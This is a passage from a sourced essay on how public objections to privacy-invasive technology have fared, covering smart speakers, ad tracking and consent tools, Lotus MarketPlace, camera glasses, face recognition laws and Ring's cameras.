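Chatrie's challenge led to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a 6–3 ruling that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtain such records. The government had argued that Chatrie chose to give Google his location, which Google's Location History service stored about every two minutes. The Court called this argument meritless because Google "repeatedly prompts" people to turn the service on, often with a warning that their devices won't work correctly otherwise. These prompts had made location sharing respectable, but agreement after repeated requests and such warnings is weak evidence of a free choice.

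The ruling's practical effect may be modest. Police can still get a warrant if they show probable cause, and the Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. Google had already moved much of its location history onto users' own phones by default, so it had less to hand over. Macdonald notes that police can still buy app data. The outcome for the trade in location data is "delayed" at best, because the trade continues even though people object when they learn of it.

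### A microphone in the kitchen

Amazon launched the Echo, the first popular smart speaker, in November 2014. Its always-on microphone raised questions about what it recorded in people's homes, who heard the recordings, and whether Amazon used them for advertising.

The design partly answers the first of these. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) explain in *Alexa, Are You Listening?* that the speaker processes sound on the device until it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", and only then sends the command that follows to the company's servers, which interpret it. The companies keep recordings of commands, and owners can review and delete them through an app. Most speakers also have a button that mutes the microphones.

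The weak point is the detector, which has to recognise the wake word in any accent and over the noise of a television. If it is too strict, the speaker fails to respond to its owner, and if it is too lenient, the speaker responds to similar-sounding words and transmits whatever is said next. According to OpenClassActions' *$68M Google Device Privacy Class Action Settlement*, lawyers in the case against Google call these errors "false accepts", meaning that the device detected a hot word nobody had spoken. False accepts capture conversation that nobody meant for the device, which breaks the one condition on which the owner accepted the microphone.

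None of this slowed early sales much. A little over three years after the Echo's launch, 16% of Americans, or around 39 million people, owned a smart speaker, according to an NPR and Edison Research survey cited in UBC's *Household Users' Privacy and Security Concerns & Expectations about Smart Speakers*. By December 2018 Americans had bought about 66 million of them, though many households had more than one.

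### Buyers and refusers

Lau and colleagues studied what distinguished people who bought smart speakers from those who didn't. In the summer of 2017 they recruited 17 users and 17 non-users around the University of Michigan, without mentioning privacy. The users kept a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker, when they decided not to, and when it activated by accident. The researchers then interviewed them at home. They interviewed the non-users on campus. These were people who had considered buying a speaker and whose main reason for not doing so wasn't the price.

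The users had bought the speakers for convenience or because they liked to own new gadgets early. Of the non-users, nine thought them not useful enough and eight refused on privacy grounds. Most of the eight did not trust the companies to keep to their terms of service, which the companies could change at any time. Two others believed the companies recorded only commands but feared hackers might listen in.

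Eleven of the 17 users said they had traded privacy for convenience or were willing to. Most were comfortable with this trade, but two had worked hard to protect their data and had stopped because it took too much time. "It was just too much to fight, and I just gave up," one of them said. Five other users tried not to think about the issue, and one had never connected smart speakers with privacy.

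Several users reassured themselves that storing everything would take too much space, or that their lives were too dull to interest anyone. Owning a smart speaker doesn't seem to correct such beliefs. In *Exploring Smart Speaker Privacy Misconceptions and Knowledge Gaps*, a student thesis with 155 participants, Scheuneman (2025) found that misconceptions were as common among owners as among people who had never used a smart speaker.

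The privacy controls did little for anyone in the Michigan study. Eleven users knew about the mute button, but only two used it, one of them to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Several people didn't trust the button, and nine said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker. Fifteen knew they could listen to their old recordings, but only one had deleted any. Another used them to check what house-sitters had asked for. The owner had agreed on guests' behalf, much as the owner of a doorbell camera does for passers-by. Six users said the speaker had activated by accident, which they found funny.

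With 34 participants from one university town, the study can't show how many Americans gave up and how many were content. It is better at showing why some people could refuse a smart speaker when phone users mostly couldn't hold out. One of the eight said that companies could listen through a phone if they wanted to, and there was "no choice in the matter", but people could simply not buy a speaker. A speaker has little network effect, and a person without one loses only some convenience.

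More people refused to buy smart speakers, or at least more of them said so. In 2018, privacy was a distant fourth among the reasons Americans gave for not owning one. By 2020 one in three cited it, according to *Privacy concerns rise significantly as 1 in 3 consumers cite it* (2020), a survey of more than 1,000 adults by the trade site Voicebot. Part of the rise could be because people who didn't mind had already bought a speaker and were no longer among the non-owners. But owners also reported growing concern, and fewer people than in earlier years said they were likely to buy their first speaker.

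### The people listening

In 2019 reporters revealed that Amazon, Apple and Google all had people listening to some users' recordings to improve the software. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS spoke to workers who analysed clips for Google. They recalled hearing private conversations that Google Assistant had recorded by mistake (Bonifield, 2026, *Google will settle its Assistant spying lawsuit for $68 million*). Users had agreed, knowingly or not, to let a computer process their commands, but people also heard recordings, including accidental ones that contained no commands. Within months Amazon let people opt out of human review, and Apple stopped it unless users opted in.

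The lawsuits took much longer. Amazon accepted a $25 million civil penalty in 2023 over children's Alexa recordings. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million over Siri, and that Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over Google Assistant while denying wrongdoing. Google's settlement won preliminary approval in March, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026), and the plaintiffs asked for final approval in August, ahead of a hearing set for 1 October. Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* puts the class at 30 million consumers. If they all claimed, each would get a little over two dollars before legal fees, about seven years after the recordings came to light. Payments of that size are unlikely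 to have changed how the companies design their speakers.

### The setting that Amazon withdrew

In 2021 Amazon went further than the opt-out and offered a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed requests on the speaker itself. This met the original objection almost completely, because the audio never left the house. But the setting was hard to find. It worked on only three Echo models, and only for users in the United States with their devices set to English, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*.

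In March 2025 Amazon emailed Echo owners who had opted out of sending it their voice commands to say that the opt-out would end on the 28th. Headlines such as *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon* exaggerated the change. The speaker still waited for its wake word, and nearly all other Echos had always sent their commands to Amazon. But the change did remove the only setting that kept commands off Amazon's servers.

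Amazon switched people who did nothing to "Don't save recordings" (Gülen, 2025, *Amazon just killed a vital Alexa privacy feature*). Under this setting, the most private default still available, Amazon would process their commands on its servers without keeping the audio. But Alexa could then no longer tell one person's voice from another's (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). Voice recognition was one of the selling points of Alexa+, the generative AI version that Amazon was about to release.

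Amazon said it was concentrating on the controls that customers used most and that worked well with generative AI, which relies on its data centres. Both reasons are believable. Alexa had reportedly lost $25 billion by 2021, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*, and Amazon hoped the new version would finally make money. Few people can have used a setting that existed on three models in one language. But low use of an obscure control is weak evidence of whether people would want it, as the iPhone reminders, which took only a tap to act on, had shown.

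Apple's location prompts lasted and Amazon's setting didn't, most likely because the prompts mainly restricted other companies. They reduced the data available to app makers and advertisers, and gave people a reason to prefer Apple's phones. Amazon's setting restricted Amazon itself, and nothing outside the company required it to keep the setting once it wanted the audio for a new product. Most of the people in Michigan who refused a speaker on privacy grounds had doubted that the companies would keep to their terms for good. By 2025, owners who had relied on the setting had already paid for their speakers, and could either accept the new terms or unplug the speakers.

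## Why did ad tracking outlast most attempts to stop it?

Apple's location prompts control which apps learn where a phone is. Advertising companies want a more general ability to recognise the same person in many places online, so that someone who looks at shoes on one website sees shoe advertisements on another. People objected to this long before smartphones. Since 2010 they have had several official ways to refuse it, but most reduced tracking very little.

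### How tracking works

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back whenever it contacts the same server, which lets an online shop keep track of what is in a visitor's basket. A third-party cookie comes from a server other than the one the visitor meant to visit. Suppose a shoe shop's page contains code from an advertising company. To load it, the browser contacts the company's server, which stores a cookie containing an arbitrary number, say 7431. When the visitor later opens an article on a newspaper's site that uses the same company, the browser sends that server 7431 and the address of the article. The company now knows that the same person looked at the shoes and read the article, though not necessarily who that person is.

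Apps can't read one another's cookies, so phones supply a substitute. On iPhones this is the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a random number from the operating system that lets apps follow a user from one app to another (*Goodbye Tracking?*, 2022).

Advertisers use both identifiers in auctions for advertising space. While the newspaper page loads, the newspaper's software offers the space to an exchange, along with a description of the page and device and usually the identifier. The exchange passes these details to many potential buyers, who look up the identifier in their own records. The shoe shop's agent finds 7431 in its records and bids more than it would for a stranger. The highest bidder's advertisement then appears, and the losing bidders also learn what the person was reading. The whole process takes a fraction of a second.

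Adoption pressure worked differently for ad tracking than for Facebook, because it fell on publishers rather than readers. Readers get little directly from being tracked, although advertising pays for much of what they read. A newspaper that stopped sharing identifiers would earn less per advertisement than its rivals, so few publishers can afford to stop alone, though many might be content if nobody tracked readers.

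### An icon and a polite request

In 2010 the American advertising industry, hoping to avoid regulation, started a programme called AdChoices. Participating companies put a small blue icon on targeted advertisements, and clicking it led to a website where people could opt out. AdExchanger's *The state of opt outs* quotes a critic who thought the icon looked like a play button, and notes that the opt-out covered only participating companies. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* found that most members met some of the requirements but often failed to mark targeted advertisements with the required link.

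Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, used transaction records from an advertising exchange to measure how many people had opted out through AdChoices. Only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an ad) went to users who had. The researchers contrast this with the strong concern that people express in surveys. The low rate could mean that the concern is mostly talk, but it fits equally well with people who cared and had never noticed the AdChoices icon, or who doubted that clicking it would help. The data can't separate these explanations.

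Researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009 so that people could flip one switch in the browser, which would then send a short "do not track" message to every site. According to *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026), every major browser adopted it, but it collapsed because no law obliged anyone to honour it. California did pass a law, but it required only that a site's privacy policy disclose how the site responds to the signal, so a company could comply by writing that it did nothing. Chrome still had the setting in July 2026, as Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) told California's privacy regulator in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*.

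People also disagreed about what the signal meant. In a survey summarised in PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Modern Advertising*, most Americans had never heard of it. When asked, most wanted it to stop companies from collecting data, which went well beyond what the industry had proposed.

In 2012 Microsoft turned on the Do Not Track signal by default in Internet Explorer 10. The main advertising industry association replied that its members did not have to honour a signal that users had not chosen. Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in 2015. The default had led millions of browsers to send the signal, but websites could ignore it because nothing enforced it.

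### Consent banners

European law looks much stronger on paper, because it requires tracking to be off by default. Since a 2009 amendment, EU rules have required websites to get consent before storing cookies they don't strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, required that consent be a clear, affirmative act, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count.

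Cookie consent banners are weak because the website writes the question and earns more if the answer is yes. Many banners put a large "Accept" button on the first screen and the option to refuse on a second. In January 2022 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Every site also has to ask separately, so people see banners all day and, as with Android's permission lists, tend to stop reading them.

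Accepting cookies on one site can also undermine a refusal on another. In a 2025 study cited by Zimmeck and colleagues, Rasaii and colleagues found that after visitors accepted cookies on one site, their browsers kept sending those cookies to the same trackers from other sites, before the visitors had answered the banners there.

### Google's plan to remove the cookie

A browser can block third-party cookies without the website's consent. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox already blocked them, at least from known trackers, when Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would phase them out within two years. Chrome handles roughly two-thirds of the world's browsing, so the phase-out would probably have ended tracking with third-party cookies.

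Google makes most of its money from advertising, and it wanted a replacement for third-party cookies before it removed them from Chrome. Its proposed replacement was the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let Chrome guess a user's interests and run part of the ad auction on the user's device, without giving buyers an identifier. In June 2021 Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies to late 2023, in July 2022 to the second half of 2024, and in April 2024 to early 2025.

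Advertisers and publishers doubted that Google's replacements for third-party cookies would bring in as much money, particularly for showing people products they had already looked at. Competition regulators worried that the change would favor Google. Google knows a great deal about people from Search and YouTube without third-party cookies, so removing them would have hurt its rivals far more. The Movement for an Open Web, an industry group, complained to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority in 2020. The authority opened an investigation in January 2021, and in February 2022 it accepted binding commitments that Google would not remove the cookies until the authority's competition concerns were resolved.

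In July 2024 Google gave up on removing third-party cookies from Chrome and said it would instead introduce a "new experience in Chrome" that let people make an informed choice (VideoWeek, 2025). As late as January 2025 Anthony Chavez, the executive in charge, was still describing a "one-time global prompt" (Digiday, *Google's latest Chrome update leaves third-party cookie phase-out as unclear as ever*). On 22 April 2025 Google dropped the prompt too. Chavez cited Google's talks with the industry (*Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, 2025). Those consulted included publishers, developers and regulators (National Law Review, *Google Announces Next Steps for Privacy Sandbox and Tracking Protections in Chrome*, 2025). In October Google withdrew most of the tools meant to replace the cookies, and Britain's competition authority released it from its commitments.

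CPO Magazine called Google's April decision an apparent surrender to the advertising industry and to technical and regulatory difficulties. That seems right but incomplete, because Google also had little reason to fight: the old system earned it a lot of money. I would stress the prompt.

Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies for all Chrome users, and it also dropped a prompt that would only have asked them what they wanted. Users can still block these cookies, but they have to look for the option in the browser's settings.

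### Apple makes apps ask

From April 2021, with iOS 14.5, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) required apps to show a standard prompt before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the user tapped "Ask App Not to Track", the operating system withheld the IDFA, Apple's advertising identifier, whether or not the app cooperated. Withholding it mattered because, as Germany's competition authority later found, no other technical method worked as well for exchanging data between companies.

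Most people shown Apple's ATT prompt refused tracking. Reported opt-in rates just after its launch were between 11% and 15%, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). The article also cites an industry average of 38% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, from Adjust, a firm that measures app advertising.

Acceptance may not have tripled, because opt-in rates can have different denominators. iPhone owners can switch off all tracking requests in the settings, so some are never asked. Suppose 25 of 100 owners have done this, and 30 of the other 75 tap "Allow". The opt-in rate is then 40% of the people asked but only 30% of all owners. Rates also differ by app, since the same person may allow tracking by a game and refuse it to a shop. PPC Land doesn't give the denominator for any of its figures. The 35% and 38% figures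 are probably comparable, but the 11–15% figure may not be comparable with them. Some of the jump from 11–15% may also come from apps getting better at asking, for instance by first showing a screen of their own that makes the case for tracking.

The effect on Meta was large but temporary. Its finance chief told investors in February 2022 that Apple's change would cost the company about $10 billion that year, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, its first full-year decline, though a weak economy and competition from TikTok also played a part. In 2023 it grew by 16%. Smaller companies may have suffered more. ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, says revenue at some app publishers fell by up to 80%, but it is a party to the complaint against Apple and chose the worst case. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, described by PPC Land, found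 that ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, so free apps did not disappear.

Tracking also continued by other means. *Goodbye Tracking?* compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after Apple's new rules. Apple's block on the IDFA worked, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies) as before. Many still collected details such as the phone's model and settings, which in combination can single out one device. Apple's rules forbid identifying devices this way, which is called fingerprinting, but the operating system can't easily prevent it, and the researchers caught some apps using their servers to agree on a shared fingerprint-based identifier. Apple's definition of tracking also leaves out anything a company does with data from its own services,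 which favours companies that have many of them. The objection to app tracking therefore partly held, because Apple could enforce its ban on the IDFA directly but enforced the rest of its policy much less well.

### The cases against Apple

Apple benefits from its own definition of tracking, as do some other companies. It sells advertising in its App Store and can target it using data from its own services without showing the ATT prompt. In a preliminary assessment, Bundeskartellamt (2025), the German competition authority, objected that other companies' apps might have to show up to four consent screens while Apple's showed at most two. It also thought that Apple's wording steered people towards refusing other companies and accepting Apple. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who points out that the button to refuse is at the top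 when another company asks and at the bottom when Apple does.

French and Italian authorities reached similar conclusions. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. The French authority accepted that protecting data was a legitimate aim but held that ATT was neither necessary nor proportionate, according to Taylor Wessing's *Current developments in competition law data protection rules* (2025). It did not require specific changes to the prompt, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT*.

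Germany's regulator did not fine Apple, but in August 2026 it made binding a set of changes that Apple had offered, though Apple rejected the regulator's assessment. Apple will remove the raised-hand warning symbol and the word "tracking" from its consent prompt. App publishers will get up to 4,000 characters, instead of a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data, and may combine Apple's prompt with the consent request European law already requires. The commitments last seven years and apply to users in Germany, although Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will reach almost all EU countries.

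The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was a free and informed decision, not more consent, and the authority says publishers must accept whatever rates result. The German data protection authorities liked ATT as it was. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects users to face longer and more complicated requests, which seems likely given the 4,000 characters. The complaint about Apple's double standard is convincing, but regulators could have fixed the double standard by making Apple ask its own users in equally discouraging words. Instead, the remedy mostly softens the wording of other companies' requests.

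### A signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding an instruction to every request not to sell or share the visitor's data, but GPC has legal backing. A 2018 California law gave residents the right to opt out of the sale of their data, and in 2020 a group of researchers, browser makers and campaigners proposed GPC as a way to use that right on every site at once. Since January 2021, businesses covered by the law have had to treat the signal as a valid request. California's attorney general enforced this rule against the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million in 2022, and the state has since brought cases against four other companies, including Disney in February 2026.

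The signal also has a practical advantage over banners. The software that manages a site's banner loads after other parts of the page, so trackers may already be running before it can pass on the visitor's choice. GPC arrives with the first request, as Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, explained at the hearing where Zimmeck spoke.

Compliance with the opt-out signal is poor, though how poor is uncertain. The privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address in March 2026 and found that 55% set advertising cookies despite the signal, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*. The article also reports that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. But Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray markets its product to lawyers who sue over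 such violations, and a cookie alone doesn't prove that a company sold anything. According to Google's documentation, it switches to non-personalised advertisements when it receives the signal. Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* tested for targeted advertising, which is closer to what users care about. Its researchers visited 40 retailers with the signal on, and 12 retailers then appeared to target them with advertisements on other sites.

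Some companies honour the opt-out signal only for visitors who appear to be in a state that requires it. US senator Ron Wyden (2026) complained to state officials that these companies guess a visitor's location from their internet address, so a Californian soldier stationed elsewhere can lose a right that Californian law still grants. According to a Congressional Research Service memo attached to his letter, at least fifteen states have laws that let residents opt out through such a signal.

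Few people have so far used Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser opt-out signal. Sourcepoint's *California mandates Global Privacy Control in all browsers by 2027* says the signal has hardly changed opt-out rates for most businesses, which Sourcepoint should be able to see because it sells consent software. This may be partly because Chrome, Safari and Edge did not build the signal in. Large sites still receive it often. According to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), Amazon received about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC switched on, though one person can send many requests.

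California's Opt Me Out Act, which the governor signed in October 2025 after vetoing an earlier version, requires every browser to include an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *California Adds Browser Privacy Opt-Out Mandate* (2025) says technology businesses opposed it because of their advertising revenue. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicted that browser makers would offer the setting across the country, since limiting it to Californians would be a nuisance. That may have been optimistic, because although Google was building the switch into Chrome by August 2026, Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported that it would probably appear only where the law requires it.

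The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would similarly let people refuse cookies with one click, stop sites from asking again for six months, and require sites to respect preferences set in the browser. In August 2026, Zimmeck and colleagues called the future of the browser requirement "uncertain".

### The default and the power to enforce it

| Way to refuse | If the user does nothing | Who can enforce a refusal |
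|---|---|---|
| AdChoices | Tracking continues | The industry's own associations |
| Do Not Track | Tracking continues | Nobody |
| European banners | Tracking should not start | Data protection authorities, one site at a time |
| Chrome's cookie setting | Tracking continues | The browser |
| App Tracking Transparency | The app gets no identifier | The phone's operating system |
| Global Privacy Control | Tracking continues | State regulators, one company at a time |

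AdChoices and ATT gave people nearly the same choice about whether to let companies track them to target ads. Under AdChoices, 0.23% of ad impressions went to people who had refused, while at least 62% of answers under ATT were refusals. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts ads, the second counts answers, and they come from different devices and years, but these differences could not plausibly produce a gap of more than 250 times.

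iPhones allow a closer comparison. Before 2021 they had a setting called Limit Ad Tracking, which since 2016 had withheld the same identifier just as firmly. Industry estimates from around 2020 put its use at somewhere between a fifth and a third of owners, which is far more than ever used AdChoices. When Apple replaced the setting with a question, refusals rose to well over half. The phone, the identifier and the enforcement were the same, so most of that rise must come from asking people instead of waiting for them to find a switch. Some of it may come from the wording, as the German authority suspected, and some from the publicity around the launch.

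Refusing ad tracking has little effect unless the refusal is enforced. Microsoft's Do Not Track default had no enforcement behind it, so it achieved nothing. European consent banners are backed by a strict legal default against tracking, but authorities must enforce it one website at a time. Global Privacy Control (GPC) has legal force, but most of the state laws behind it require users to choose the signal themselves, so it can't be on by default. From 2027, a switch in every Californian browser will make refusing easier, and use should rise, but people who never open the settings will still be counted as willing to be tracked.

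Apple's redesigned App Tracking Transparency (ATT) prompt is due in Germany around the middle of December 2026. It will have much friendlier wording but the same default and enforcement, so it will be a useful test of why ATT worked. If most Germans still refuse tracking, the original wording was not the reason.

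## Where did privacy resistance hold?

Marketers kept detailed files on American households long before web cookies existed. One of the first mass protests against those files ended the product it targeted, but the data went on sale again within ten years.

### Lotus MarketPlace

In April 1990 Lotus, the software company behind the 1-2-3 spreadsheet, announced MarketPlace: Households with the credit bureau Equifax. The $695 CD-ROM would have given businesses the name, address, age, sex, estimated income and spending habits of 120 million people in 80 million households. The best argument for the disc was that it would have let small shops target their mailings as precisely as large companies, which could already get such data.

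Defenders of Lotus's disc argued that it revealed nothing new, as defenders of Facebook's News Feed later did. But the disc made that information available to many more people, and Lotus could not remove a name from copies it had already sold.

By January 1991 more than 30,000 people had asked Lotus to remove them from the disc. That was one in 4,000 of the people on it, a smaller share than protested against Beacon. Some were customers who threatened to stop buying 1-2-3, which mattered far more to Lotus than a mailing-list product. On 23 January the companies cancelled MarketPlace: Households, two months before it was due to ship. In their announcement, carried by the mailing list TELECOM Digest, they blamed public misunderstanding and the unexpected cost of dealing with the privacy issues. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991), they still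 insisted that their safeguards had been sufficient.

In August 1991 Equifax stopped selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files, at a cost of $11.5 million a year. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the decision as part of a wider fight over credit bureaus. New York and ten other states had just sued TRW, a rival bureau, partly for selling consumers' names to marketers.

By 2000 the data was on sale again. Experian and InfoUSA were selling lists online that covered as many as 120 million households, with estimated income, marital status and hobbies, the Los Angeles Times' *For Sale* reported. A list of women with incomes above $75,000 in one retirement community cost $11.75. People could punish Lotus by buying another spreadsheet, but most had never bought anything from InfoUSA, so they couldn't boycott it. The protest delayed the practice by about a decade.

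### Cameras on the face

In April 2012, Google announced Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, with a camera and a microphone. Early users paid $1,500 for it. EPIC's *Google Glass and Privacy* explains why this bothered people who were used to phone cameras: someone filming with a phone has to hold it up, but a Glass wearer could start recording with a tap, a word or a wink. Unlike the wearer, the people nearby had not agreed to Google's terms.

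Members of Congress wrote to Google about its Glass headset in May 2013. Google then said it would approve no face-recognition apps for the device until strong privacy protections were in place. More than thirty privacy officials from around the world also wrote to the company in June. At least 13 bars and restaurants in San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle banned Glass, according to ABC7 News' *Backlash grows over people wearing Google Glass*. In one San Francisco bar, a man ripped the device off a customer's face. Gizmodo looked for a case of a wearer being punched and found none, though many people remember it happening.

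Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015, saying it hoped to bring back a cheaper version (DW, *Google to stop consumer sales of Glass*, 2015). A business edition lasted until March 2023, according to Silicon UK's *Google Glass Ends For Business Users*.

Privacy objections may not have been what ended Google Glass. It also strained people's eyes, ran out of battery quickly and cost as much as a good laptop, and any of these could have made it fail. A better product is a fairer test of the objection, and so far the objection hasn't stopped one. In 2023 Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica introduced camera glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans, starting at $299. They had sold 2 million by February 2025, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025), and EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025 alone (*Q4/Full Year 2025 Results*,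 2026).

Growth has since slowed. Revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026). In the third quarter, the company's wearables revenue, which also includes hearing devices, rose by only 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Analysts quoted in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* think privacy was one of the worries behind the earlier fall in the company's shares, but nobody has shown that privacy concerns put off many buyers.

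The ordinary look probably also helped by making the new glasses harder to notice. A bartender could spot Glass from across the room and ask the wearer to leave. Europe's data protection authorities pointed out in October 2026 that people near the new glasses may not realise they are being recorded, and recommended noticeable lights or sounds. Gizmodo reports that some people call them "pervert glasses" and that influencers use them to film women without their knowledge.

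Objections to smart glasses now come from institutions rather than bar customers. New York banned the glasses from all 1,240 of its courts in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*). Meanwhile, Meta was making the recording light harder to tamper with and testing glasses that would sense their surroundings all the time. Other courtrooms, schools and theatres have also banned smart glasses (Parvez, 2026, *Some places have already banned AI glasses*). Norway's government wants a temporary ban in places such as schools, clinics and gyms with changing rooms, and may extend it to parks and beaches (ABC News, 2026, *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban*).

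In California, by contrast, the legislature passed a bill to penalise people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places like changing rooms and doctors' offices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad, though he accepted that the risk was real (Sataua 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). ITIF, the think tank behind the "panic cycle", also opposes bans. Its analyst Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, proposes punishing misuse under existing laws and adding a general federal privacy law. A blanket ban would prevent uses such as describing a street to a blind wearer, and Norway is considering exceptions for vulnerable groups.

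The objection to wearable cameras therefore counts as "delayed", by about ten years. Rules for particular places may still make it a partial win.

### Face recognition and the Illinois law

In 2010 Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in members' photos, and it turned the suggestions on by default. Its software converted each face into a template, a string of numbers describing the face's features, and compared it with the templates of the uploader's friends.

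Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's face template or fingerprint. Victims can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any further harm. Illinois users sued Facebook under the act in 2015 on behalf of nearly 7 million people. At one violation each, Facebook stood to lose between $7 billion and $35 billion.

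Facebook settled an Illinois lawsuit over its face recognition system for $650 million, and claimants received nearly $400 each. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook shut the system down everywhere and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

The law can't be the whole explanation, since Facebook could have switched off face recognition in Illinois alone. The company cited growing public concern and unclear regulation, and it was also under heavy political pressure that autumn. The feature was useful, too. It told blind users who was in a picture, and it could warn people when a stranger posted a photo of them. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned it on after the company started asking.

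Facebook deleted its face templates but kept the technology. In 2024 Meta brought face recognition back to detect scam ads that use celebrities' faces and to verify the identity of people locked out of their accounts. That year it also paid Texas $1.4 billion over the old tagging system, under a law similar to Illinois's. Illinois softened its own law the same year, so that repeated scans of one person now count as a single violation.

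In February 2026 reporters learned that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag, which would let people wearing its glasses identify those around them. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* describes an internal memo that called a "dynamic political environment" a good time to launch, because privacy groups would be busy elsewhere. Meta planned to show the feature first at a conference for the blind. That was shrewd publicity, but blind people also have the strongest case for the feature, because sighted people can recognise their friends without help. EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and the states to keep Name Tag off the market.

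In June WIRED found inactive facial recognition code in Meta's smart glasses app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. Meta removed the code a day later. A spokesman called the work exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026), and the company said it had made no decision (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). The objection has partly held, but Meta has not promised to leave the feature out.

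### Ring's cameras

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, provides better evidence of what biometric laws do. In December 2025 it launched Familiar Faces, which recognises regular visitors, although Senator Edward Markey had repeatedly urged it not to. Ring did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which all have biometric laws. The company, product and complaint were the same everywhere, so the laws are the obvious explanation for the difference.

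The larger row began with a Super Bowl advertisement on 8 February 2026 for Search Party, a Ring feature that looks for lost dogs. A dog's owner posts a photo, and software searches footage from nearby outdoor Ring cameras. If it finds a match, it alerts the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip. Ring said the feature was reuniting more than one dog a day with its family. But the searching is on by default, and viewers could easily imagine the same cameras looking for a person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of abuse, and Markey wrote to Amazon (WKBW).

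Four days later Ring cancelled a different project, its planned partnership with Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras log licence plates in more than 5,000 American cities. Gizmodo explained that police could have used Flock's software to ask Ring owners for footage, and that owners could have refused. The companies said the project would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) points out that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock.

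The objectors have so far stopped the planned police link between Ring and Flock, but Ring kept Search Party, the feature it had advertised. Owners can still turn Search Party off one camera at a time, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*. Flock may have lost more than Ring, even though it had not made the advertisement, since several cities suspended or ended their contracts with it (Fortune 2026). The objectors had some leverage because Ring's doorbells have many competitors and a city council can decline to renew a contract.

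### Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, designed to survive resizing and recompression, and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations. The cryptography hid the result from both the phone and Apple until an account reached about 30 matches. Apple could then open the matching photos, have an employee review them, and report the account. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

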